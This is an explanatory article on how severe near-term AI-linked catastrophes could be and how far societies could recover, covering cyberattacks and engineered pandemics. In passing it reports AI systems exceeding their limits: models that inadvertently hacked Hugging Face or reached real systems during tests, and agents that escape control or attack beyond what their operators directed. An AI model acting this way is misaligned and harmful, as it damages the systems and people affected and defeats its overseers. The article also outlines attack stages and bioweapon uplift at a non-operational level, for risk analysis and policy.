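# How severe near-term AI-linked catastrophes would be, and how far societies could recover from them

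## What counts as a catastrophe, and what recovery means

An AI-linked catastrophe is an event that causes more death, loss or disruption than ordinary emergency services can handle, and in which an AI system was the attacker's tool, part of the weapon or decision process, or the agent that did the harm. Discussion of the near term, meaning roughly the five years after late 2026, centres on large cyberattacks, engineered pandemics, military disasters and AI agents that escape human control. Researchers, governments and AI companies disagree about which of these deserves the most concern. They disagree partly about facts, and partly because people use "catastrophe" for events that differ in size by a factor of millions and seldom state whether they mean the immediate damage or the damage that remains ten years later.

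An official who has to divide a fixed budget among these dangers would usually start by comparing their risks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, defines risk as "the combination of the probability and severity of a harm". Suppose, with invented figures, that a cyberattack has a 50 percent chance of happening within five years and would cost $10 billion, while a pandemic has a 0.5 percent chance and would cost $1 trillion. Multiplying probability by cost gives $5 billion for each, so they tie. The cyberattack ranks first by likelihood and the pandemic ranks first by worst outcome. None of these comparisons shows how much of the loss the country could recover. It would probably restore its services within weeks or months of the cyberattack, but it could not recover the many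 lives lost in the pandemic.

### The thresholds in use

Legislators have set the lowest threshold for a catastrophe. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers of frontier models, meaning models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's archive copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property.

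Besides meeting the numerical thresholds, an incident must involve a model that behaved in one of the ways the statute lists. The model must have given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in carrying out a cyberattack or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The statute excludes harm from information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form, as well as lawful activity of the federal government.

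New York originally set its "critical harm" standard at 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's law firm summary *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the original standard with California's definition. It also does not count a fall in share value as a loss of property, so a breach that wiped $50 billion off a company's market value but destroyed only $200 million of data and equipment would not meet the threshold.

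AI companies have their own definitions. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sets out when a model needs stronger safeguards before release or during development. It defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it set this bar high so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet its obligations under the California law and European rules, uses a much lower threshold of more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion. The higher threshold may change. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a revision was under way. In *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, OpenAI was still applying the existing framework to its newest model.

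Researchers tend to set the bar higher still. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and then revise their ratings. The scale ran from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). "Substantial" harm meant 1 to 99 casualties or losses of $1 million to $100 million. "Severe" harm meant up to a million deaths or losses of $100 million to $10 billion. "Catastrophic" harm meant more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or civilisation-scale intangible damage, such as global democratic collapse. The published scale has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives several million fatalities as an example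 of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasters in earlier tournaments were asked about 800 million deaths.

The hypothetical events below show how much the definitions differ. In each one, the AI system is a frontier model under the two state laws.

| Event | California and New York laws | OpenAI, severe harm | Saeri and colleagues, catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent that nobody supervises attacks payment firms and destroys $2 billion of data and equipment. Nobody dies. | Yes | No | No |
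| Criminals direct an AI system at every step of a cyberattack that costs $150 billion. Nobody dies. | No, because humans oversaw the attack | Unclear: "hundreds of billions" | Yes |
| A model gives expert help, unavailable from public sources, towards a pathogen that kills 20,000 people. Losses stay under $100 billion. | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same kind of help leads to a pathogen that kills 2 million people. | Yes | Yes | Yes |

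On a plain reading of the state laws, a cyberattack directed by criminals could cost any sum and still not be a catastrophic risk, because the clause on cyberattacks covers only conduct without meaningful human oversight. Much of the difference between the definitions comes from their purposes. In California and New York, a developer must report to the state when a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm, so a low threshold adds little burden. OpenAI uses severe harm to decide which capabilities to track most closely. Its framework calls for halting further development at the upper level of those capabilities until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, so a low threshold would impose a heavy burden.

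The definitions also imply exchange rates between money and lives, which nobody seems to have chosen deliberately. Dividing the money threshold by the casualty threshold gives $20 million per casualty in the state laws. OpenAI's definition gives roughly $100 million, taking $200 billion and 2,000 people as the lowest figures that fit its wording. The Delphi scale gives $100,000 per death, so a $100 billion cyberattack that kills nobody ranks level with a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their anchors may not be equivalent, and that experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, such as financial loss. Their finding that 18 of 24 AI risks carry at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within five years is therefore not a forecast of mass death, and any assessment of recovery needs to count money and deaths separately.

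### Three ways AI can enter an event

A person or group that wants to cause harm can use AI as a tool. The AI system provides uplift, an increase in what they can do, by writing malicious code, finding a flaw in software, or explaining why a laboratory step keeps failing. The harm stops growing when the attackers stop or when someone cuts off their access to the AI. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can cut off access by closing an account, but nobody can do this with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may download and run.

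AI can also be part of a weapon or of a decision process. Examples include a drone that selects its own target and software that recommends targets to a commander or warns of an incoming missile. An armed force chooses to deploy these systems, and the danger comes from error, speed, and officers who accept recommendations they had no time to check, rather than from an attacker's misuse. The thresholds in the previous section cover this role poorly. If AI-assisted targeting sent a lawful American strike to the wrong building and 300 people died, the death toll would be six times California's threshold, but the exemption for lawful federal activity would still exclude the strike. The three areas that OpenAI tracks most closely are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, none of which concerns AI in a chain of command.

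Finally, an AI system can itself be the agent, doing harm that no person directed. In the extreme case, called loss of control, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible.

Chin draws a similar distinction by asking whether a risk comes from humans, AI, or a combination, with a wide spectrum in between. The two distinctions don't match exactly, because a weapon can contain AI whether or not a human makes the final decision. An AI's role may also change during an event. A criminal who launches an agent against one company is using a tool, but if the agent goes on to attack others that the criminal never named, it is no longer just a tool. Saeri and colleagues had the same problem separating deliberate use of AI as a weapon from dangers inherent in what AI systems can do. They concede that an AI helping to synthesise a bioweapon plausibly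 belongs in both categories.

AI's role determines who can stop the harm, and under the state laws it can determine whether the event counts at all. An investigator would have to establish how much human oversight an attack had before anyone could apply the California definition.

### What can be restored

Recoverability describes whether people can restore what they lost, how fully, and what doing so would require. It depends on the kind of loss, and a single event usually causes several kinds.

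Services such as electricity, payments, water treatment and hospital appointments are the easiest to restore. The lost days can't be recovered, but once the services resume, they work as well as before. Property is harder to restore because someone has to build or buy a replacement. A burnt-out transformer or a wiped server has a price and a delivery time, and insurance or public money can cover the price if the loss is not too large for either. An attack that only scrambles software may leave every machine intact, so technicians can reload the software from backups. If an attack makes equipment destroy itself, restoring service also requires manufacturing replacements.

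Other losses cannot be restored with labor or money. Deaths are the clearest example. Privacy is another, since backups can restore access to stolen medical records but cannot make them secret again. People sometimes regain trust, territory and control, but only if somebody else cooperates or gives way. A bank can get its systems running again within days and still lose its depositors. A government that lost a province while its communications were down does not get it back when they return. The same is true of control over an AI system that has copied itself to computers its developer cannot find. Bengio and colleagues include this difficulty in their definition of a loss of control scenario, which has "no clear path to regaining control".

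Most of the thresholds above ignore these distinctions. The state laws set theirs by casualties and dollar losses, regardless of how long the harm lasts. The Delphi scale includes permanence only indirectly, by listing "authoritarian lock-in" as an example of intangible harm at its top level. Saeri and colleagues themselves suggest that lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Chin reports that earlier work lists reversibility as a dimension of harm, but leaves it out of the seven dimensions used in the paper.

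OpenAI comes closest to a test of recoverability. It adds a capability to the list it tracks most closely only if the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it at once, or that it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists. A regional blackout is instantaneous, but engineers can usually reverse it. The slow spread of a self-copying AI system might cause little noticeable harm at first and have no remedy later. Both would meet the criterion, so a planner cannot use it to judge which would be worse to address only after it happens.

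### Resilience and the measurement of lost service

Bengio and colleagues define resilience as the capacity of a society's systems to "absorb, adapt to, and recover from" a shock. It helps to add resistance as a first stage, since the best outcome is that the shock does no damage. A hospital resists a cyberattack if its software has no open flaw and the intruder can't get in. It absorbs the attack if the computers fail but the emergency department carries on with paper charts, and it adapts by sending routine patients to other hospitals. It recovers when it has rebuilt the systems and worked through the backlog. Money spent on resistance doesn't help the hospital once the intruder is inside, so a planner has to consider the stages separately.

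Engineers have a standard way to put absorbing and recovering into one figure. They plot the level of service over time, as a share of normal, and measure the area between that line and full service. If Q(t) is the share of normal service at time t, the shock comes at time 0 and service is back to normal at time T, the lost function is

L = ∫₀ᵀ (1 − Q(t)) dt

When time is measured in days, L is measured in days of full service. If service drops at once and crews restore it at a steady rate, the area is a triangle, so L is half the initial loss multiplied by the repair time. A total outage that crews repair steadily over 10 days loses ½ × 1 × 10 = 5 days of full service. A 20 percent loss that they repair steadily over 200 days amounts to ½ × 0.2 × 200 = 20 days, four times as much as the total outage.

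Better absorption makes the triangle shallower, and faster recovery makes it shorter. Delay does more harm when the initial loss is deep. If crews cannot begin work on the total outage for three days, the loss equals 8 days of normal service instead of 5. A recovery time means little without a stated level of service. Service returns to 90 percent of normal on day 9 after the total outage and on day 100 after the partial one. But if the standard is 80 percent, the partial failure requires no recovery, because service never fell below that level.

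The measure has weaknesses, some of them serious here. It treats five days with no water as equal to fifty days with a tenth less water, although people could die in the outage and would put up with the shortage. For essential services, a planner therefore also needs to set a minimum level of supply. The measure leaves out deaths, and it doesn't account for how many people lose the service unless someone multiplies by the population. It also breaks down when the loss is permanent. If service stays at 95 percent of normal, the lost function grows by about 18 days every year, overtaking the 10-day blackout after 100 days and the 200-day failure after 400. Because the total never stops growing, the result depends entirely on when the analyst stops counting.

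These distinctions leave four questions on which the main views about AI-linked catastrophe differ. The first is likelihood, or how probable each kind of event is within about five years. The second is recovery time, or how long people would wait for a stated level of service or normal life to return. The third is attribution, or whether investigators could establish what caused the event and who was responsible before leaders felt they had to respond. The fourth is permanence, or what would never come back. Two people who agree on every probability and repair time can still rank the dangers in opposite orders if one counts days of lost service and the other counts permanent losses.

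## The view that a cyberattack will be the first catastrophe

People who worry most about cyberattacks usually accept that a pandemic could kill far more people, but they expect a disastrous cyberattack sooner because attackers already have most of what they need. A cyberattack takes a computer, an internet connection and an AI model, while making a pathogen takes a laboratory, materials and practical experience. A cyberattack costs little, and an attacker who fails can try again the next day. There are also many targets, since companies and governments still depend on software written long before AI systems could search it for mistakes.

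Both supporters and opponents of AI hold this view. *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported on conversations with more than 50 leaders in government, AI, business and cybersecurity, all of whom expected constant, highly disruptive attacks over the following 18 months. Horacio Rozanski, chief executive of Booz Allen, a contractor that sells cyber defence to the US government, called that month's run of outages the "fog before the war". He expects AI agents to attack "at the speed of thought" once they reach their full potential. The hedge fund Bridgewater is investing on the assumption of a one-in-three chance of an economically destabilising attack within a year.

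After OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter with more than 100 other technology and financial organisations, including Google and Microsoft. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*, the signatories predicted that AI-enabled attacks would become more numerous and more complicated in the months ahead. They urged organisations to make cyber defence "an immediate leadership priority" and to fix the weaknesses in their own software. They wanted governments to coordinate communication with industry, and leading AI companies to give defenders of critical infrastructure access to AI, money and training. They also described a "defenders' window", a period in which defenders can use AI to repair weaknesses that have built up over years.

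Booz Allen and several of the signatories sell the defences they recommend, and AI companies benefit when their models seem powerful. These commercial interests can't explain why critics who want AI development stopped gave VandeHei and Allen the same forecast. But both groups forecast frequent disruption, which is a much weaker claim than catastrophe. In the leaders' best case, people would occasionally lose access to their bank or to air travel for a day, which would probably fall below every threshold in the previous section.

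Experts agree less about what a catastrophic attack would look like. In February, journalists asked former senior officials and security experts about this for Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, was sure that an attack of unprecedented scale would come, perhaps in one year, perhaps in five. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cyber defence agency, expected "a quiet evolution of familiar tactics". Others thought a series of smaller attacks could do as much harm as one large one.

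### How an attack grows

An attacker first needs a flaw, meaning a mistake in software that lets an outsider do something its owner never intended. Finding flaws used to depend on a limited number of skilled people, so many went unnoticed for years. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), attributes the danger to old weaknesses that people "tolerated for far too long" and that attackers can now find and exploit at scale. He does not think AI has created new ways to attack.

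The attacker next gains entry, either by writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw, or by using a stolen password. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly through basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

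Once inside, the attacker spreads to other machines. The security company CrowdStrike found that intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from their first foothold to other internal systems, Axios reported. Attacks usually spread between organisations through something they share, such as a software product, a cloud service or a maintenance contractor. A single weakness at a supplier can expose hundreds of its customers, including those with well-maintained networks.

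Most intrusions end with stolen or scrambled data. The harm becomes physical if the attacker reaches the computers that run pumps, valves, generators or freezers. Engineers often design such equipment to last decades, and it can stay in service long after its maker stops updating the software.

AI can raise the risk at each stage, and the gains multiply. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of different kinds of attack, each with the same four factors:

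expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

If AI doubled all four, expected harm would rise sixteenfold. The chance of success is itself a product, because an attack fails if any necessary step fails. A moderate gain in reliability at each step can therefore make the whole attack much more likely to succeed. If an attacker completes each of six steps 70 percent of the time, the attack works about 12 percent of the time. At 90 percent per step, it works about 53 percent of the time.

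Murray and colleagues asked nine security experts to estimate AI's effect on one attack scenario, and used language models to simulate experts for all nine scenarios. In seven of the nine, the AI systems of 2025 already raised the estimated harm. No single factor accounted for most of the increase, which suggests that AI adds to both the quantity and the quality of attacks. The team advises against using its exact figures for decisions. The human experts disagreed most about factors with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers.

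More attacks can also make the average victim wait far longer for help, even if each attack is no worse than before, because the specialists who rebuild networks can only help so many victims at a time. The formula leaves this out. If 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year and succeed 2 percent of the time, there are 20 successful attacks. If AI doubles the number of groups, the attempts each one makes and their success rate, there are 160. A country whose specialists can rebuild 50 networks a year could help all 20 victims, but if there were 160, 110 would still be waiting at the end of the year.

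Human attackers have generally had to choose between attacking many targets and attacking a few carefully. Kevin Mandia, who founded the security firm Mandiant, told Axios that a major attack would hit a few targets or one industry because nobody would waste their best resources on everything. That argument weakens as AI makes skilled labour cheaper. Amazon's researchers had already found a Russian-speaking group using AI to plan and carry out successful attacks on more than 600 Fortinet firewalls.

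### What the models can do

The best evidence of current ability comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government that tests models on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute built its hardest range with strong security controls and deliberately left no route in, so a model had to find one that nobody had planned. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the designers had also worked through the likely threats and put the network through a security review.

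Both of OpenAI's Astra models broke into the network without human help in every completed run, while the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its completed runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. At that price, a thousand attempts would cost $50,000, though slower runs would probably cost more. No model had completed the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company until April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did.

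The test made the attack easier in several ways. The institute switched off the safeguards that make public versions of the models refuse such work. No security team was watching the network, so conspicuous activity had no consequences. A mistake in the setup also gave the models a head start. The test used only one network. Twelve successes out of twelve are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably defeat Zero Energy, but they are little evidence of what share of real companies it could break into.

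*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports more mixed results from a more varied test, in which models had to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, compared with 14, 15 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top "Elite" category. After early tests of Astra, OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the company's "Critical" cyber level, which covers models that can, for example, develop working exploits for many hardened real-world systems without human intervention. The best-protected targets may still be much harder to attack than a typical company network.

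Mythos Preview had prompted a similar argument in the spring. Anthropic considered the model dangerous enough to limit access to selected organisations, which used it to secure their own software through Project Glasswing. Sceptics suspected exaggeration. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguished two skills that the debate had treated as one. To measure one of them, writing exploits, the researchers combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index. They found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

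The evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws was weaker. Twenty-one notable organisations recorded 142 percent more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent more in May. But Anthropic was also supplying up to $100 million of AI use, so the increase may reflect much more searching as well as a better model. In curl, a heavily audited piece of networking software that other AI tools had reportedly already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview mainly saved human time by raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better.

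Breaking into an office network does not by itself let an attacker move machinery. Booz Allen tested whether AI models could take that further step in an isolated laboratory containing industrial equipment. Townsend (2026) reported in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that the models met every objective in eight scenarios. In one case, they went from a breach at the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. A laboratory cannot reproduce all the manual overrides and alert operators of a working plant, and Booz Allen sells protection against such attacks. Still, the result weakens the case that unfamiliar equipment alone would delay an AI agent for long.

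### The attacks on supermarket refrigeration

On October 12, 2026, French supermarket chains reported that attackers had taken over the refrigeration in their stores. The finance minister estimated that the attack had affected about 700 of the country's 10,000 supermarkets (Charlton and Durbin, 2026, *Cyberattacks hit European supermarket chains and disrupt refrigeration systems*). The group that owns Intermarché and Netto reported 300 affected stores, and Coopérative U reported 80, most of which kept their refrigeration running. The attack also reached Carrefour and Monoprix. According to the broadcaster BFM-TV, the attackers forced the equipment into continuous defrosting and set temperatures as high as 50°C.

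Stores threw away food, and some display cases were still out of service the next day. Paris prosecutors indicated that the attack had also started fires, according to AFP's *French supermarket chains say cyberattack forced refrigerator shutdown* (2026). The prosecutors opened an investigation into the damage. The minister called the attack "a wake-up call for everyone" but told Parliament that France's food supply was not at risk.

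The attackers had targeted modules that let technicians control refrigeration remotely. France's cybersecurity agency knew of many compromised units made by the Danish company Danfoss and the American company Copeland. Danfoss said most of the affected systems were older products that no longer received updates, and Copeland traced the problem to a discontinued generation of controllers. In August the security firm Claroty had described flaws in both companies' refrigeration platforms and found many controllers on the Danfoss system that anyone could reach over the internet.

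The day after the attack, Charlton and Durbin described AI's role in it as unclear. Christopher Whyte, a security researcher at Virginia Commonwealth University, told them that such an attack was "not too difficult", so the attackers may not have needed AI. Whyte found the scale unusual, as well as the apparent absence of any ransom demand or data theft. Another academic speculated that an AI company's experiment might have gone wrong.

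A second wave followed three weeks later, on November 2. AFP's *Fridge cyberattack hits supermarkets across Europe* (2026) listed incidents in Belgium, Estonia, Finland, Ireland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Portugal and Sweden. In most places few stores were affected, such as 13 SuperValu stores in Ireland, six of about 800 Coop stores in Sweden, and about 15 of Carrefour's 700 in Belgium. Coop's freezers were working normally again the same day. Cole's *European countries hit by supermarket freezer cyberattacks* (2026) put the spoiled food at millions of euros, far below California's $1 billion threshold. Nobody had claimed responsibility for either wave, and Xinhua's *Refrigeration disruptions hit supermarkets across Europe amid cybersecurity concerns* (2026) reported that authorities had not established whether the November incidents were connected.

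The two waves support part of the argument that a cyberattack will be the first catastrophe. Old equipment from a few manufacturers let attackers cause physical damage in hundreds of buildings at once, and in Portugal the attack appears to have come through an outside company that managed the refrigeration. The waves don't support the claim that AI makes such attacks possible. They also show how variety limits damage, since about 93 percent of French supermarkets escaped and most shoppers could buy their food at another store.

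### What limits the damage

Most cyberattacks cause financial losses and delays. To kill many people, an attack generally has to interrupt something that keeps them alive, and the interruption has to outlast the backup. A hospital with working generators and paper records can get through a night, but after a week it may have cancelled operations and sent ambulances to hospitals that are already full. The same is true of clean water and winter heating, because households have little in reserve and most central heating stops without electricity. Michael Sulmeyer, a former US defence official, told Axios that it would be only "a very small step" for criminals who already extort hospitals to have an AI model pick out vulnerable ones. That same month, the University of Mississippi's hospital system closed all its clinics after a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand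 payment.

The best-known official or industry scenarios involve electricity, because so much else depends on it. *Business Blackout* (2015), by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies, describes a hypothetical attack in which malicious software damages 50 generators in the north-eastern United States and about 93 million people lose power. Some areas get power back within 24 hours, but others wait weeks. Water pumps stop, ports close, and deaths rise as health and safety systems fail. The estimated cost to the American economy is $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version.

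Lloyd's regarded the scenario as improbable but technologically possible. The scenario's losses would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm even if nobody died. Those losses depend heavily on the assumption that the attackers physically damage the generators. If the attackers could only switch the generators off, operators could restart many of them without waiting for repairs, and the losses would be much smaller. The scenario predates AI agents. AI could make such an attack more likely by helping an attacker reach many power stations at once, but it would not change how long it takes to repair a generator.

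Attackers' motives also limit the damage. Criminals want victims who can pay, and a government that blacked out American cities would risk war. Britain's NCSC judges in its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), that AI is unlikely to change hostile groups' goals fundamentally, though it is highly likely to make those groups faster and more efficient. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, told Axios that an attack could happen without such a motive if a group outside any government lost control of its own AI agents and they hit something poorly protected, such as water or food supply. The attackers in France asked for no ransom, so the wish for payment may not restrain every attacker.

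### Whether defenders gain as much

One objection is that defenders have the same AI systems and several advantages. They can search their own source code for flaws before anyone attacks, and AI companies give them early access to the strongest models. When a defender removes a flaw, no attacker can exploit it. If AI finds flaws faster than programmers create them, software should eventually become much safer.

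Software makers are fixing flaws at record rates. Horne noted that major providers now repair hundreds in a single update. He also noted that the volunteers and companies behind Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, had patched more than a thousand in its core in one month, as Martin reported. The security company Palo Alto Networks, a Glasswing partner, said that frontier models did a year's worth of its testing in under three weeks, according to Epoch AI.

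However, publishing a fix protects only the people who install it. Suppose a hospital takes 21 days to test and install an update, and attackers need 30 days to work out from the update how to exploit the flaw. The hospital is then safe by nine days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, the hospital is exposed for 19 days, and installing updates in 10 days would still leave it exposed for eight. These figures are invented, but such delays do happen. Sabcobel, a Belgian refrigeration company, told AFP that it had begun securing its installations after the French attack. Three weeks later, about 10 percent were still not fixed, including some in the shops that attackers hit in November. Owners of equipment that no longer receives updates must replace it or disconnect it from the internet.

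Defenders also have more to lose from a mistake. Martin reports that Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, argues that they cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little if its agent crashes a stranger's server, but a bank whose agent crashes its own payment system has caused the outage it was trying to prevent. VandeHei and Allen found that most of the malfunctions in November, when a Microsoft service failed and US regulators grounded flights, appeared to come from organisations trying to secure their systems. Defenders will therefore cause some of the disruption that people blame on attackers.

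Until the autumn, the evidence favoured the defenders. In September, and again in early November, officials saw a surge in fixes without a matching rise in attacks. Then, on November 24, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Both findings can be true, since attackers may have been switching to AI faster than the total number of attacks was growing. The agency attributed the rise to freely available hacking tools combined with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The weaknesses attackers exploited were not new, so organisations could have closed many of them without AI.

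## The view that an engineered pandemic would be the worst

Many biosecurity researchers consider an engineered pandemic the worst of the AI-linked catastrophes, even if a damaging cyberattack is much more likely. They reason that a contagious disease keeps spreading after the attacker has left, because it multiplies inside the people it infects and crosses borders with them, and that the deaths it causes can't be undone. A cyberattack, in contrast, stops doing new damage once technicians shut the intruder out, and they can rebuild most of what it broke.

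AI developers reason similarly. Anthropic says it focused its early tests and safeguards on biological weapons because the consequences could be so severe. It also notes that every safety framework from a leading AI developer mentions biological risk.

Much of the worry is about how many people could carry out an attack. Suppose that 30,000 people have the skill to start a pandemic, and that one person in a million would want to. The expected number of people with both the skill and the wish is then 0.03, so there is probably nobody who has both. If AI gave 3 million people the skill, the expected number would rise to three. These figures are invented, and people who train for years in biology may be more or less likely than others to want to start a pandemic. But the calculation shows why developers test whether a model can help novices, even though an expert would get further with the same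 help.

Others worry more about experts, because AI might let a trained team make a disease worse than any known. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about which group gains more from AI.

### How contagion changes the toll

A non-contagious agent harms only the people who come into contact with it. If 10,000 people breathe it in and one in ten dies, it kills 1,000. A slow diagnosis would raise the toll by delaying treatment, but never above 10,000. The anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 were an attack of this kind. Such an attack could easily pass California's threshold of 50 casualties. To cause the million deaths described as catastrophic in the Delphi survey, the attacker would have to expose more than a million people directly.

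A contagious agent keeps spreading from its first victims without further action by the attacker. Suppose an attacker infects 100 people, and new infections double every week until doctors recognise the outbreak. The government's response then makes new infections halve every week. Suppose also that one in a hundred infected people dies.

| Week in which the response begins | New infections that week | Total infections | Deaths |
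|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 102,400 | About 307,000 | About 3,100 |
| 13 | 819,200 | About 2.5 million | About 25,000 |
| 16 | About 6.6 million | About 20 million | About 197,000 |

If infections double every week, each three-week delay multiplies deaths by eight, even when the disease and the quality of the response stay the same. In general, if infections double every T weeks, a delay of d weeks multiplies deaths by 2^(d/T). If infections doubled every two weeks, a three-week delay would multiply deaths by about 2.8.

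Real outbreaks are less regular than this. Growth slows as people recover with some immunity or start avoiding crowds, which would lower the figures in the last row. But a government would struggle to trace the contacts of 6.6 million new cases a week, and patients who couldn't get a hospital bed would be more likely to die.

Contagion also makes a disease a poor weapon for most purposes. Nobody can control whom it infects, and an army that released it would probably infect its own soldiers and their families. That should deter most governments and most terrorists with political demands. It would not deter someone who wanted to kill as many people as possible, and it would not prevent an accidental release.

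### From intention to outbreak

An attacker would have to plan the attack, acquire what it requires, produce the agent and release it. AI could help at each of these stages, but probably not equally.

Planning is mostly reading, comparing options and organising work, which language models do well. Anthropic asked specialists in biological and chemical defence to try to develop catastrophic scenarios with Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the specialists found it very strong at choosing scenarios and at logistics, and very reliable for reviewing published research.

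Materials have to come from suppliers, some of whom check what customers order. Evaluators test whether models can design orders of synthetic DNA that would pass those checks and still work. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten target pathogens. Anthropic doubts that a good score means the designs would work in a laboratory, and plans to drop the test. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, gave an answer full marks for the first time when it tested a version of GPT-6 Astra without safeguards. Its reviewers were unsure that the answer would be practical.

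Experiments tend to fail at the production stage, often for reasons that aren't in any manual. AI models can suggest what went wrong, and newer ones can process photographs or videos of the work. Other AI systems, trained on biological data, can design proteins and even whole viruses. Bengio and colleagues describe one that generated a heavily modified virus from scratch, though the virus infects only bacteria. They also cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools, which found that only 3 percent had any safeguards.

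There is little public evidence about release. Studying how AI might help with weapons, or publishing the findings, could break national security laws or the treaty that bans biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers often use harmless substitute tasks instead, and that governments keep much of the relevant data secret.

As with a cyberattack, one failed stage ends the attempt, so help with the easiest stages makes little difference. Suppose the chance of success is 80 percent for planning, 30 percent for acquiring materials, 5 percent for producing the agent and 50 percent for releasing it, which gives the whole attempt a 0.6 percent chance. An AI system that guaranteed successful planning would raise that to only 0.75 percent, while one that doubled the chance of producing the agent would raise it to 1.2 percent. The most useful evidence is therefore about laboratory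 work, which is also the hardest part to study.

### Models against expert virologists

Most of the evidence comes from written tests. For SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, virologists wrote questions, some with images, about experiments that had gone wrong. Each question lists several statements, and a test-taker gets credit only for picking exactly the true ones. The 36 experts who took the test averaged 22.1 percent. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8 percent on 322 of the questions, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In 2025, an older OpenAI model, o3, had already outscored 94 percent of the experts.

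Models from more than one company have outscored experts, and on more than one test. On a similar test about human pathogens, all 13 models compared in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) scored between 48 and 61 percent, above the expert reference score of 31 percent. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI's previous flagship outscored every human expert on all four tests of knowledge. The largest gain over its predecessor came on questions about facts that only a handful of specialists know.

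Models do not outperform top scientists on every test. OpenAI also asks them to explain how to correct serious errors in published laboratory procedures. Astra scored 41 percent, below the 54 percent that marks the top fifth of the 19 scientists who took the test. It would have scored only 45 percent if OpenAI had counted every refusal as correct.

People with no expertise can get much of this knowledge from AI models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices who could use several leading models did better than novices with only the internet on seven of eight sets of computer-based tasks. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices sometimes made the results worse.

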